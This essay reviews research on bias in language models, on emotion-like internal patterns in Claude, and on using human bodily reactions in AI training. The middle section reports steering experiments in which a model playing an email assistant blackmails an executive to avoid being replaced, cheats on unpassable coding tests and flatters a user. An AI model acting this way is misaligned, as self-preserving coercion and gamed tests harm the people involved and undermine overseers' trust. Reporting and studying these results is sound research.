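Companies train chatbots not to express prejudice, and when questioned directly, the chatbots usually don't. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested eight such models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. One standard benchmark includes questions that can't be answered from the information given, so only a stereotype would favour one answer over another. On 98 per cent of these questions, GPT-4 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information.

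The team then gave the models lists of words and asked them to write one of two group labels beside each. The score is the share of words in each category that received the stereotypical label, added together, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences, which gives

$$\frac{5}{7}+\frac{5}{7}-1\approx 0.43$$

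When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, the highest possible score. Across the eight models, the team found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

The models' decisions were biased too, though less strongly. When GPT-4 wrote short profiles of two job candidates and then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one, it was more likely to recommend the white candidate as the executive. It also tended to suggest inviting Jewish friends to a religious service and Christian friends to a party. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same gap between direct and indirect tests in ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

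In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after its training as an assistant. The training cut the model's agreement with openly racist associations from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. But when the model only had to pair "black" or "white" with other words, its stereotypical choices rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent, where 50 would be unbiased. In the smaller 8B version, the team found that the trained model represented "black" and "white" in these lists mainly as colours. They hypothesise that the model's learned safeguards start to work only when it represents the subject as race, which would explain why the word lists didn't trigger them. When they inserted internal activity from a prompt plainly about race into the smaller model, its biased choices fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent.

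The researchers triggered this alarm by giving the model a concept, so feeling played no part in it. Their result also makes the word lists harder to interpret. If a model reads "black" as a colour, it may pair the word with "revolver" because of the colour of revolvers rather than racial bias. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the trained 70B model made the stereotypical choice only 38.5 per cent of the time. Lists of this kind therefore probably exaggerate racial bias, but that doesn't account for the job recommendations, which also disadvantaged candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names.

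Some newer models show less bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) identifies people's groups through typical characteristics instead of naming them. Three commercial models showed almost no bias on these questions when the passage contained the answer. But these are the easier cases, because stereotypes have the most influence when better information is missing.

### Judging people by their dialect

Models can also respond to a group that nobody has mentioned. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, studied African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in the dialect ("I be so happy") and translations into standard American English ("I am so happy"). They then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with particular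 adjectives. Both versions had the same meaning, so any difference had to come from the dialect.

When the team asked GPT-4 about African Americans by name, its strongest associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in the dialect, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The team also invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of dialect users and 22.8 per cent of standard English users. These figures include tweets that weren't translations of each other and so could differ in topic. The models had to choose, although a sensible answer would have been that a tweet proves nothing. The experiment therefore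 shows which way they lean when forced to decide, not what a chatbot would normally tell a court.

People make similar judgements. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners found a Black speaker more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker gave an alibi in African American English. Training on human ratings didn't remove this prejudice from the models. GPT-3.5, which had such training, described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3 did, but its associations with the dialect showed no statistically significant improvement.

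The prejudice persists in some later models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three of them rate tweets on 12 traits. All three generally gave the dialect worse ratings, and the gap grew when they rated both versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about 52 per cent. This matters because employers usually compare applicants with one another. Some of the largest gaps were on how articulate and sophisticated a tweet was, so the models may partly have been marking down informal English. Unlike in Hofmann's results, telling the models which dialect they were reading often made the bias worse. But a dialect label isn't the same as the name of a racial group, and training against racist statements may not cover it.

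The study that comes closest to bodily prejudice, Abdullah and Orji's *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), had ten models judge people as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. For prospective tenants, the models were about 3 per cent more likely to produce a negative adjective after a sentence in African American English than after the same sentence in standard English. The figure was about 24 per cent for neighbours and about 22 per cent for roommates. People who avoid a group often accept its members at a distance but not next door, and the models reproduced something like this pattern without any experience of living near people.

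Another explanation is that the models understood the dialect less well. The two varieties in the study that were hardest for models to predict, African American English and Nigerian Pidgin, also attracted the most negative adjectives. Sometimes a variety made opposite words more likely at once. For example, both "louder" and "quieter" became more likely for roommates who spoke Nigerian Pidgin, which seems more like confusion than a stereotype. The Pidgin results also didn't follow the pattern of social distance, because the penalty was largest for tenants. All the effects were small, and only modestly larger than those from swapping "likes red" for "likes blue".

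A model with poor understanding could still produce harmful results. Munch-Jurisic traces part of people's interaction discomfort to the extra effort of talking to someone whose manner is unfamiliar. A model that predicts a dialect badly has a rough equivalent of that effort, and in both cases the speaker may end up worse off.

### How an averted gaze gets into the text

Unlike dialect, a stiffened posture doesn't appear in text, but it can still affect what people write later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 equally able people from each of two groups apply to a firm. The interviewers are at ease with one group and tense with the other, and hire 30 people from the first and 20 from the second. Over the next few years, journalists quote each person hired ten times. The newspapers then contain 300 expert quotations from the first group and 200 from the second, and no article mentions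 the tension. A model trained on those articles would learn to associate the first group's names more strongly with expertise. The articles wouldn't show whether the cause was ability, preference or uncomfortable interviews.

The firm's own records may not help. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes Rivera's finding that recruiters at elite firms favoured candidates who shared their leisure activities, cultural references and way of presenting themselves. The recruiters called this organisational fit. A model trained on their notes would learn who "fits", but not that the word may have stood for the recruiter's own comfort. References and invitations could reflect the same comfort, since a manager writes more warmly about a colleague he has had coffee with.

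Prejudice also leaves gaps in the training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up as little as 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. The programs that score a model's answers during training also tend to rate mainstream English higher.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the less visible prejudice survives because developers lack measures against it. Developers know about open racism, so they filter it out and train against it, but they do nothing comparable for the subtler kind. Avoidance is an extreme case because it may leave no offensive sentence to delete.

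Better records wouldn't remove every bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite an experiment in which models came to favour some invented groups over others, although the candidates were equally good and no text about the groups existed. They also describe hiring experiments in which people working with a biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly when the bias was moderate, and resisted only when it was extreme. These decisions will shape the text used to train later models.

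A model can also turn what it has learned back into physical behaviour. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested models on tasks such as choosing a robot's facial expression and its distance from a person. The models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. A robot guided by such labels could keep away from someone as a frightened person does, without feeling fear.

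### One encounter, three records

For example, a white landlady might show a flat to a Black pharmacist. The first record of the viewing contains only what they say. She tells him to come in, he remarks that the rooms are brighter than in the photographs, and she asks about his work. She says there has been a lot of interest and that she will let him know by Friday.

A reader of this transcript could infer that the landlady was polite and noncommittal. Nothing in it suggests prejudice or rules it out. A language model given the same transcript would have no more evidence than the reader.

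The second record adds gestures and distances. The landlady keeps one hand on the open door and stays two metres away. As the pharmacist walks towards the kitchen counter, the landlady picks up her handbag and moves it to her other side. While he describes his job, she looks at her watch. He takes his hands out of his pockets and steps back.

Now a reader could infer that she was uneasy or in a hurry, and that he had probably noticed. Anyone familiar with accounts like Yancy's would suspect prejudice, and a model might too, because it can learn from them what moving a handbag can mean. But she might have been hurrying to another viewing at six, or she might move her handbag near any stranger.

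The third record adds their pulses. Hers rises from 70 to 95 beats a minute when she opens the door, before he has spoken. His rises from 72 to 90 just after she moves the bag. The timing suggests that she wasn't reacting to anything he said, and that the bag mattered to him. We still can't tell whether she was afraid of him, afraid of seeming racist, or out of breath from the stairs.

In this case, a reader can learn far more about possible prejudice from the gestures than from the pulses, and might learn even more from a longer written record. Suppose that over a year she offers a second viewing to 12 of 20 white applicants and to 4 of 20 Black applicants with similar incomes and references. That would be much better evidence of discrimination than one raised pulse, although it wouldn't show whether discomfort was the cause. A model limited to text is at a serious disadvantage when judging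 a single encounter, but less so when it has a record of how often each group was offered a second viewing.

### Is it better to feel no discomfort?

A model clearly has one advantage over the landlady, because it can't act on fear of the man at the door. It has no heartbeat that could make it readier to see a gun in his hand, as the heartbeat seemed to do in Azevedo's experiments. But fear is only one source of unequal treatment. If a letting agency asked a model to rank written applications, it could rank the pharmacist lower because of what it had learned to associate with his dialect, before he even reached the door.

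Models also seem less defensive than people. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT to reconsider its stereotyped word associations, it immediately pointed out the bias in them, whereas the white student shouted at Yancy. But ChatGPT's quick agreement may not show insight, because a chatbot trained to please its users might admit just as readily to a bias it hadn't shown. A fair test would also ask it to reconsider unbiased answers. Admitting a bias in one conversation also doesn't retrain the model for the next user.

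ChatGPT had also produced the associations before anyone questioned them. If noticing and correcting a prejudice unprompted requires the unease that people feel when they catch themselves in one, a model without that unease would correct itself only when somebody prompts it.

Apsel and Jones found evidence against this. They repeated the word-list test on 15 stereotypes, using models from four companies, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They did not tell the models to look for bias.

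| Model family | Bias score without reasoning | Bias score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT comparison involves two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference. The Claude comparison only switched reasoning on or off. Reasoning didn't weaken associations in general, since it had no such effect on words like "cause", which are neutral in themselves but often appear in unpleasant contexts. Some models have apparently learned to recognise social stereotypes and correct for them when they can reason. All four families lack bodies, so their training more likely explains the difference between them.

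A person's discomfort is an unreliable warning of her own bias, since the interviewer's stomach tightened at the candidate as well as at her own unfairness. A model has neither reaction, so it lacks both a possible source of bias and a possible warning of it.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues go further, arguing that models amplify human bias and that many of these biases are growing with each generation. Given the results for o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and the models in *ImplicitBBQ*, that last claim looks too broad. Lehr owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from AI, though the authors say the company didn't fund the article.

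To find out whether models are fairer than people, researchers would need to give both the same decisions. Abdullah and Orji describe a study in which one man telephoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, he got fewer appointments when he used African American or Chicano English. Abdullah and Orji's own experiment measured the probability of adjectives, which can't be compared directly with appointments. Dialects are easier to compare with a model, because a researcher can submit the same application thousands of times and change only the dialect, which wouldn't be practical with a landlord. This advantage comes from being able to repeat the test, not from the model's lack of feeling.

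### Having a bias and recognising one

Most of these experiments measure a model's own bias, not its separate ability to recognise prejudice in the landlady. A model might rank the pharmacist's application unfairly and still explain correctly why moving the handbag could have hurt him, while another that ranks applications fairly might interpret the second record as only a woman checking the time.

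A test of recognition would need pairs of scenes, in text and on video, that differ only in whether there was a slight. In one scene, the landlady moves her bag as the pharmacist approaches, and in the other she moves it because the tap is splashing the counter. Researchers would have to count false alarms as well as misses, since a model that labelled every such movement racist would never miss a slight. They should also ask some models to describe what happened, without mentioning prejudice in the prompt. They could build the set along the lines of Lazar's labelled video clips, though those concern the broader task of noticing morally relevant facts in general.

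Bias can also make a system worse at recognising abuse. Abdullah and Orji cite a 2021 study by Matan Halevy and colleagues, which found that programs for detecting toxic language were more likely to flag text in African American English than text with the same meaning in standard English. Such software could therefore silence some of the people it is meant to protect.

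## Do language models already have states that work like feelings?

A model that can't feel uneasy about its own bias might still have an internal state that has the same effect. Researchers have found states in one Claude model that function partly like feelings. Strengthening a pattern linked to desperation made the model cheat more often, and weakening one linked to nervousness made it more likely to blackmail someone. Critics reply that these states are too brief and too easily changed to count as the model's own. It is also unclear how much they affect the model's moral judgements, because the experiments mostly measured its behaviour.

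### Finding a pattern and changing it

Researchers look for a functional emotion by finding the model's pattern for that emotion, strengthening or weakening it, as in the tests of "blissful" and "hostile", and checking whether behaviour changes as they would expect from the emotion. This is easier in a model than in a person because every component of a model can be inspected, as Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, points out. The group considers it debatable whether such work can teach us about emotion in brains.

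Sofroniew and colleagues based each of their patterns for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 1,200 short stories that the model wrote. They told it not to name the emotion and to convey the character's state through actions, thoughts, dialogue and physical sensations, so the stories about nervousness often mention sweaty palms and hammering hearts. The "nervous" pattern is therefore partly a summary of how people write about bodily signals. To isolate it, the team subtracted the average activity for all the emotions, much as Yu and colleagues did with moral concerns, and removed components that also varied in neutral text.

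To strengthen a pattern, they added it to the model's activity while the model was working:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,N\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activity at some point in the network, $\mathbf{v}$ is the emotion's direction scaled to length 1, and $N$ is the typical size of the activity at that depth. The team chose the strength $\alpha$. A value of 0.05 pushes the activity towards the emotion by 5 per cent of its typical size, and a negative value pushes it away.

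### Desperation, calm and nerves

In one test, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. Alex learned from company emails that it would soon be replaced, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of replacing it, was having an affair. With its internal patterns left unchanged, the model blackmailed Kyle 22 per cent of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern by 0.05 raised the rate to 72 per cent. Weakening that pattern by the same amount, or strengthening the "calm" pattern, reduced the rate to zero. The released version rarely behaves this way, partly because it tends to recognise the scenario as a test.

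Other patterns had more complicated effects. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the result doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. A little extra anger increased blackmail, but a lot led Alex to expose the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. People in a rage also ruin their own plans, but it is easy to think of an emotional explanation for almost any result after seeing it. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had predicted each emotion's effect beforehand.

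The nervousness result is closest to the younger sister's tight stomach. Without interference, Alex usually expressed some ethical concern even when it chose blackmail. When the team weakened the "nervous" pattern, Alex blackmailed more often and had fewer scruples. In one transcript it reasoned that "preserving marriages from infidelity has moral value". The pattern seems to have restrained Alex, as the sister's unease restrained her when she asked to sleep on the plan. But this is only one invented scenario, and Alex was deciding what to do itself, whereas the sister was judging her brother's proposal.

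The team also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they raised the strength of the "desperate" pattern from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent. Strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced cheating.

In general, weakening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model harsher, but strengthening them made it more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, so a model with warmer internal states wouldn't necessarily judge better. For example, one user claimed to paint disasters before they happened. Without any change to its internal states, the model politely disagreed and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With "loving" strengthened, it praised the user's extraordinary intuition and recommended painting sunrises.

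Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that many other internal processes contribute to blackmail and cheating, and that their artificial stories may have introduced irrelevant features into the patterns. They studied their own company's model, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* notes that their work had not yet been peer-reviewed.

In some examples, they also observed a pattern without changing it. When a user asked how to get young, poorer players to keep spending on a game of chance, the "angry" pattern was active while the model worked out what was wrong with the request, and it faded as the model refused. The pattern may have contributed to the refusal or only accompanied it. The same uncertainty applies to disgust in people.

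A sceptic might say that the researchers only changed which character the model was writing. Sofroniew and colleagues largely agree about where the patterns come from. In their summary for general readers, they compare the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's emotions affect the performance. They point out that the assistant is also a character the model plays, so whatever shapes the character shapes what the system does. If Alex had access to a real email account, Kyle would receive the same threat even if the model was only playing a character.

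### When a narrator's emotion changes the verdict

Emotional language in a prompt can also change a model's moral verdicts, without anyone altering the model's internals. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 disputed situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each one twice, once with a positive emotion and once with a negative one. For example, "Completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet" in one version, and "sadness" replaced "relief" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

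Positive emotions raised the average rating in six of the seven models, and negative emotions lowered it in five. Ratings changed most in Qwen-3-8B, by +1.21 and −1.15 points. Smaller models generally shifted more. Positive emotions raised ratings by 0.92 points in the smaller of two Llama models and by 0.47 in the larger. GPT-5.1's ratings shifted by only +0.12 and −0.24, and both kinds of emotion slightly lowered Gemini 3 Flash's average rating.

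Some emotions went against the general pattern. The models judged acts more acceptable when the narrator felt remorse and less acceptable when the narrator felt relief. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows the narrator knows the act was wrong, while relief implies that the narrator expected to get into trouble. If so, the models were treating the emotion as information about the narrator, which is sometimes reasonable. A man who feels joy as he throws his son out of the house is probably more callous than one who feels sad, though it's less obvious that the act itself is worse.

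The second set of cases is better evidence of error. It contains 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four that differ by only a few words. In one group, a woman expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. The researchers added the same emotion to every claim in a group, so the emotion gave no reason to prefer the unreasonable claims. Even so, the models sometimes rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones. The rate reached 20 per cent of groups for the smaller Llama model with negative emotions, and was 3 or 4 per cent for GPT-5.1.

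To compare the models with people, Saim and Jiang had four annotators rate 100 of the Reddit situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one annotator's ratings shifted the way most of the models' did. The researchers conclude that models differ from people here, but four annotators are too few to show how people in general respond. Each annotator also rated all three versions and may have noticed that only the emotion had changed, whereas the models rated each version separately. The average shift for positive emotions was larger in the annotators than in GPT-5.1, so any gap there is limited to the smaller models.

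The experiment shows that emotional text can shift a model's verdict, sometimes in the wrong direction, but it doesn't show that the model was in an emotional state. In the disgust experiments, researchers changed the feelings of the people making the judgements, whereas here the emotion belongs to the narrator. A model could respond to that emotion just by knowing how people talk about remorse. Saim and Jiang think that models may have absorbed links between emotion and judgement from text written by people whose feelings affected their verdicts. A closer equivalent of the disgust experiments would be to strengthen a model's "angry" pattern directly and then ask it to rate acts that have nothing to do with anger.

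### Emotion without character

*Functional Emotion Without Character*, published in September 2026, accepts that Claude's patterns influence its behaviour but argues that they don't amount to character, meaning a stable organisation of dispositions to feel and respond in certain ways. It draws on Aristotle's distinction between a person who acts well despite temptation and one who has no wish to act badly. Two people might both return a lost wallet, even though one of them very much wants to keep it. An onlooker couldn't tell them apart unless the wallet held enough money for the tempted person to give in and keep it.

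According to the paper, current models lack three things they would need for character. The first is a stake of their own. A person's fear concerns something that could harm them or what they care about, whereas a model can describe a threat without being in any danger. The second is a lasting history. A chatbot can thank someone warmly, but it doesn't usually remember being helped and feel indebted as a result. Storing old conversations wouldn't be enough if the record only added more text to the prompt. Past events would have to change how the system evaluates new ones.

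The third is a stable set of values tied to a sense of which commitments are its own. The paper cites a 2024 study by Grgur Kovač and colleagues, in which the values that models expressed became less stable as conversations grew longer. It also cites a 2025 study by Runjin Chen and colleagues, who could monitor and alter a model's character traits through directions in its internal activity. The paper takes these findings to suggest that a chatbot's personality is an adjustable setting that the system does nothing to maintain. The second study is weaker support than it seems, because drugs and brain injuries can also change a person's character, and that doesn't show the person had none before. Values that become less stable during an ordinary conversation are a more serious problem, though those of newer models may be more stable.

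Meeting all three conditions wouldn't make a system good. According to the paper, a machine with lasting dispositions could be reliably cruel or deceitful, and one with an interest in its own survival could be dangerous.

### Does a useful warning need a bodily need behind it?

The best reply to this argument is that a state can guide judgement without meeting any of those conditions. A smoke alarm has nothing to lose in a fire, but people are still right to listen to it. Suppose a chatbot has a pattern that becomes active when someone proposes deceiving a vulnerable person, and the pattern makes the chatbot slow down and ask what that person would want. The pattern would do for the three siblings what the younger sister's stomach did for her. Even Goldenberg and Gross don't treat a body as necessary for emotion.

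A personal stake can also make judgement worse. Courts don't let judges hear cases in which they have money invested. Alex turned to blackmail when it faced replacement, and strengthening desperation made blackmail more likely. The sister's own health and safety didn't depend on what happened to the car. She was concerned for her mother, although she may have learned such concern only because she has needs herself.

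*Functional Emotion Without Character* partly accepts a version of this reply. The signal doesn't have to travel through nerves or wires, and even a loop made of text would qualify if it really limited what the system could do next. But a flat battery stops a robot whatever anyone writes, while a sentence saying that the battery is low can be contradicted by the next sentence or overruled by an instruction.

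For moral judgement, the equivalent worry is that someone could remove the model's warning by describing things differently. The brother might only need to describe the plan for the car as an act of love. People's feelings can also change when something is described more kindly, and better training might make a model's warning harder to remove without giving the model bodily needs. So the reply refutes the claim that a state must have a need behind it to guide a judgement, but it doesn't show that a learned pattern will still work when someone has a reason to get around it.

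The paper proposes testing this by disturbing a model's internal activity for some time, then stopping and checking whether the model returns to its earlier disposition without a reminder. Researchers would compare it with a second model that behaves equally well in ordinary tests, but only because a prompt tells it to. If both recovered in the same way, the test would not have distinguished a lasting disposition from obedience to a prompt.

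### Comparing a bodily signal with a learned pattern

| | Bodily signal | Learned emotion pattern |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A change in the body, which a situation, an illness or a missed meal can cause | The content of what the model reads or writes |
| Does it persist? | Often for minutes or longer, even when the person's attention moves elsewhere | Usually only while the emotion is relevant to the text at hand |
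| Can it conflict with what the system says? | Yes | Yes, at least when researchers strengthen it |
| Does it cost the system anything? | Yes, in energy, discomfort or danger | Nothing that researchers have shown |

A learned pattern can't be hunger mistaken for disapproval, but it may still carry over from one part of a conversation to another. In an experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user said his marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words. The "happy" pattern stayed stronger in the "really good" version while the model processed the party description. This was sensible, since the state of the marriage affects what the party means. A similar carry-over could bias the answer if a user spent an hour describing a cruel landlord and then asked about an unrelated quarrel, though the experiment didn't test this.

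The team looked for a pattern that continuously records a character's emotional state but didn't find one. They trained a program to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker was hiding, and it was right 76 per cent of the time on invented dialogues similar to its training data. On ordinary documents, though, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. The "desperate" pattern also faded soon after Alex sent its threat and returned to routine email, whereas a person who had just blackmailed a colleague would probably still be shaken. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong standard for a model that can look back at any earlier word. By looking back, the model could detect that something was upsetting. But a tight stomach is useful partly because it keeps bothering people after they change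 the subject, and a pattern that fades with the subject can't have that effect.

Embodied prejudice centrally involves a conflict between a signal and what a person says, as when a woman sincerely rejects racism and still clutches her purse. Something similar happened in the programming tests when researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern. The model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, which gave a reader no sign of the cause. However, the researchers had created that conflict themselves. They also found separate patterns for emotions that a situation implies but a speaker doesn't show. One of these, for unexpressed anger, was active when the model answered users' insults politely, and again as Alex wrote its carefully worded threat. The team thinks these patterns represent the act of hiding an emotion rather than a suppressed emotion, because strengthening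 them had little or no effect on blackmail and, in other tests, made characters deny their feelings.

The difference in stakes is harder to dismiss. A racing heart uses energy, nausea is unpleasant, and someone who ignores thirst for long enough will die. A model does much the same calculation for each token whether its "desperate" pattern is strong or weak. The closest example to such stakes in Sofroniew and colleagues' work is a long programming session, in which the pattern rose as the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. Running out would presumably have left the job unfinished. But the pattern might have risen in the same way in response to a false message about the token budget.

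*Functional Emotion Without Character* suggests testing this by giving one agent a supply of computing power that can actually run out, and another only a description of such a supply. If both agents changed their plans in the same way, the description would be enough to explain the behaviour. If only the real limit made an agent reorganise its work, that agent would have something closer to a need of its own, which is what some engineers are trying to build into machines.

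## Can bodily signals be supplied by a route other than words?

Engineers can train a machine on people's bodily reactions without putting those reactions into words, and they can also give a machine internal needs. Both methods have worked on a small scale. A simulated car crashed less while learning to drive when its training discouraged it from entering scenes that would alarm a driver. Simulated agents learned to share food when one agent's hunger partly counted as the other's. Neither experiment involved a language model or a moral question. More ambitious proposals, for machines whose own vulnerable bodies would lead them to care about people, are still mostly theoretical.

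### What ratings keep of a rater's reaction

Chatbots may already receive a faint trace of people's bodily reactions through the stage of training that uses human ratings. In the procedure Kadambi and colleagues describe, people choose between answers, and their choices train a second program, called a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's answers in place of the human raters.

Suppose a rater reads two replies to the siblings who want to sell their mother's car. The first helps them word the story about the garage, and the second asks whether their mother knows. The first makes the rater's stomach tighten, so she marks the second as better. In a common version of the method, the reward model gives the replies scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and adjusts them to fit people's choices through the formula

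$$P(\text{second preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_2-r_1)}}$$

If the second reply scores 2 points more than the first, the reward model expects about 88 raters in 100 to prefer it.

The rater's choice leaves out most of her reaction. It doesn't record which sentence made her uneasy, or whether she was uneasy at all, since another rater might pick the same reply because it is shorter. With many raters, the reward model can learn how widely people share a preference, but not how strongly each person feels it. If everyone slightly prefers one reply, their choices look the same as if everyone found the other horrifying.

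Researchers could test how much bodily reactions contribute by giving ginger to half the raters and a placebo to the rest. They could then train one reward model on each group's choices and compare the scores the two models give to mildly disgusting replies.

### A driver's pulse as a reward

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used a bodily reaction more directly. They recorded the fingertip pulse of four experienced drivers while each steered a car through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes. This pulse gets smaller when people are startled or anxious, because the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs. In one recording, the pulse began to shrink before the driver hit a wall while swerving to avoid something else.

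The researchers then trained a network to predict the size of the pulse from the driver's view of the maze. It could estimate how alarming a new scene would be without anyone wearing a sensor. A software agent learned to drive in the maze with a reward that combined this prediction with success at its task:

$$\hat r=\lambda r+(1-\lambda)\tilde r$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, such as driving fast, and $\tilde r$ is the predicted pulse, which is larger when a driver would be calm. The researchers chose $\lambda$, the weight on the task reward.

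An agent that loses points only when it crashes has to work out which of its earlier turns was the mistake. The predicted pulse falls as the car gets close to a wall, so the agent gets a warning before it crashes. The researchers tested agents on keeping up speed, travelling far from the start and reaching a goal. On all three tasks, agents with a suitable mixture of task and pulse rewards learned faster than agents with either reward alone. The best fixed mixture on the speed task was one quarter task reward and three quarters pulse reward. When the pulse was the only reward, the agent stayed safe by hardly moving.

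They also tried starting with the pulse reward alone and reducing its share with each attempt at the maze. This agent generally drove for longer before crashing than one trained with the best fixed mixture of rewards. The result fits the idea that feelings matter more for learning morality than for making individual moral judgements, although an agent learning to drive through a maze is only distantly comparable to a child learning morality.

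The network might only have been measuring the distance to the nearest wall. To check, McDuff and Kapoor replaced the predicted pulse with a reward that rose with that distance, and the agent did worse. They think the network had also responded to other dangers, such as turning too fast in a tight space. They may be right, but they tried only one distance-based reward, and one that also accounted for speed might have worked as well as the predicted pulse.

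The main results also came from a single driver's data. The network's typical error in predicting his pulse was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for the other three drivers. McDuff and Kapoor say that the other drivers' data gave similar results.

The agent predicted human drivers' alarm without having a pulse of its own. That was enough to make it avoid walls as a nervous driver would, which is part of what fear does. But the drivers were reacting to threats to themselves. A network trained on such reactions learns what alarms people, and many wrongs don't alarm the people who commit them. The brother who proposed selling the car may have been calm, in which case a network trained on his pulse would have learned that the plan was fine.

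Reactions other than fear can also serve as training data. McDuff and Kapoor mention a study in which people's smiles helped train a program that drew sketches. After that training, its sketches produced more positive expressions in other people. Training a model for moral judgement this way would require reactions that distinguish approval from disapproval, and the pulse may be too crude a signal for that.

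### Reading disapproval from the brain

Gherman and Zander (2024), in *Decoding Moral Judgement from Text*, looked for that distinction in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In a pilot study, three people wore 64-electrode caps and watched 16 news videos about immigration, racism, sexism and homosexuality. After each video, they read ten short statements, one word at a time. The researchers told participants that the statements were strangers' comments from the internet, but had written them with ChatGPT's help.

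The last word of each statement determined its moral position. After a video about the persecution of gay people in Uganda, for example, one statement said that they deserved freedom and another that they deserved prison. Participants pressed a key to agree, disagree or say they were unsure. The researchers discarded any answer that didn't match the one they expected, then trained a program to classify the brain's response to the last word.

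The program distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones, such as "concept", with 77 to 78 per cent accuracy. Its average accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent in distinguishing statements that people agreed with from those they disagreed with. It did better than chance for just one of the three participants, and only with one of the two methods of analysis.

Even the better result may have little to do with morality. The charged words always ended a statement and stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds, while the neutral words appeared within statements and disappeared sooner. The program could therefore have learned to recognise the end of a sentence, or the moment when people prepare to answer. A fairer test would also put neutral words at the end and show them for as long as the charged ones.

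Gherman and Zander hope that brain responses could eventually replace or supplement explicit ratings in the training of language models. A signal that fails to distinguish approval from disapproval can't replace ratings, because training requires knowing which answers to favour. It might still supplement them. The rater's choice would show which reply she preferred, and her brain response might show that one word in the other reply had affected her much more than the rest. Such responses would restore some of the detail that ratings lose, if larger studies can measure them reliably.

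For their next study, Gherman and Zander plan to recruit only people with clear views, such as those who strongly support immigration and strongly oppose racism. This should make the two kinds of response easier to tell apart. But a model trained on the results would learn from the reactions of people chosen for their opinions, and it might work badly for undecided people.

### A need as a distance from a set point

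Instead of borrowing people's reactions, engineers can give a machine internal variables that it has to keep within limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, provide the basic mathematics. An animal has a set point, or ideal level, for each of several variables, such as temperature and blood sugar. Its "drive" is a measure of how far it is from those set points:

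$$D(H)=\left(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_i$ is the present level of variable $i$, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $n$ and $m$ control how steeply the drive grows with distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r=D(H_{\text{before}})-D(H_{\text{after}})$$

On this definition, the value of food depends on how hungry the animal is. A meal is worth a lot to a starving animal, while more food can be a punishment to one that is already too full. When $n > m > 1$, the same amount of food is worth more to a hungrier animal, as experiments have found.

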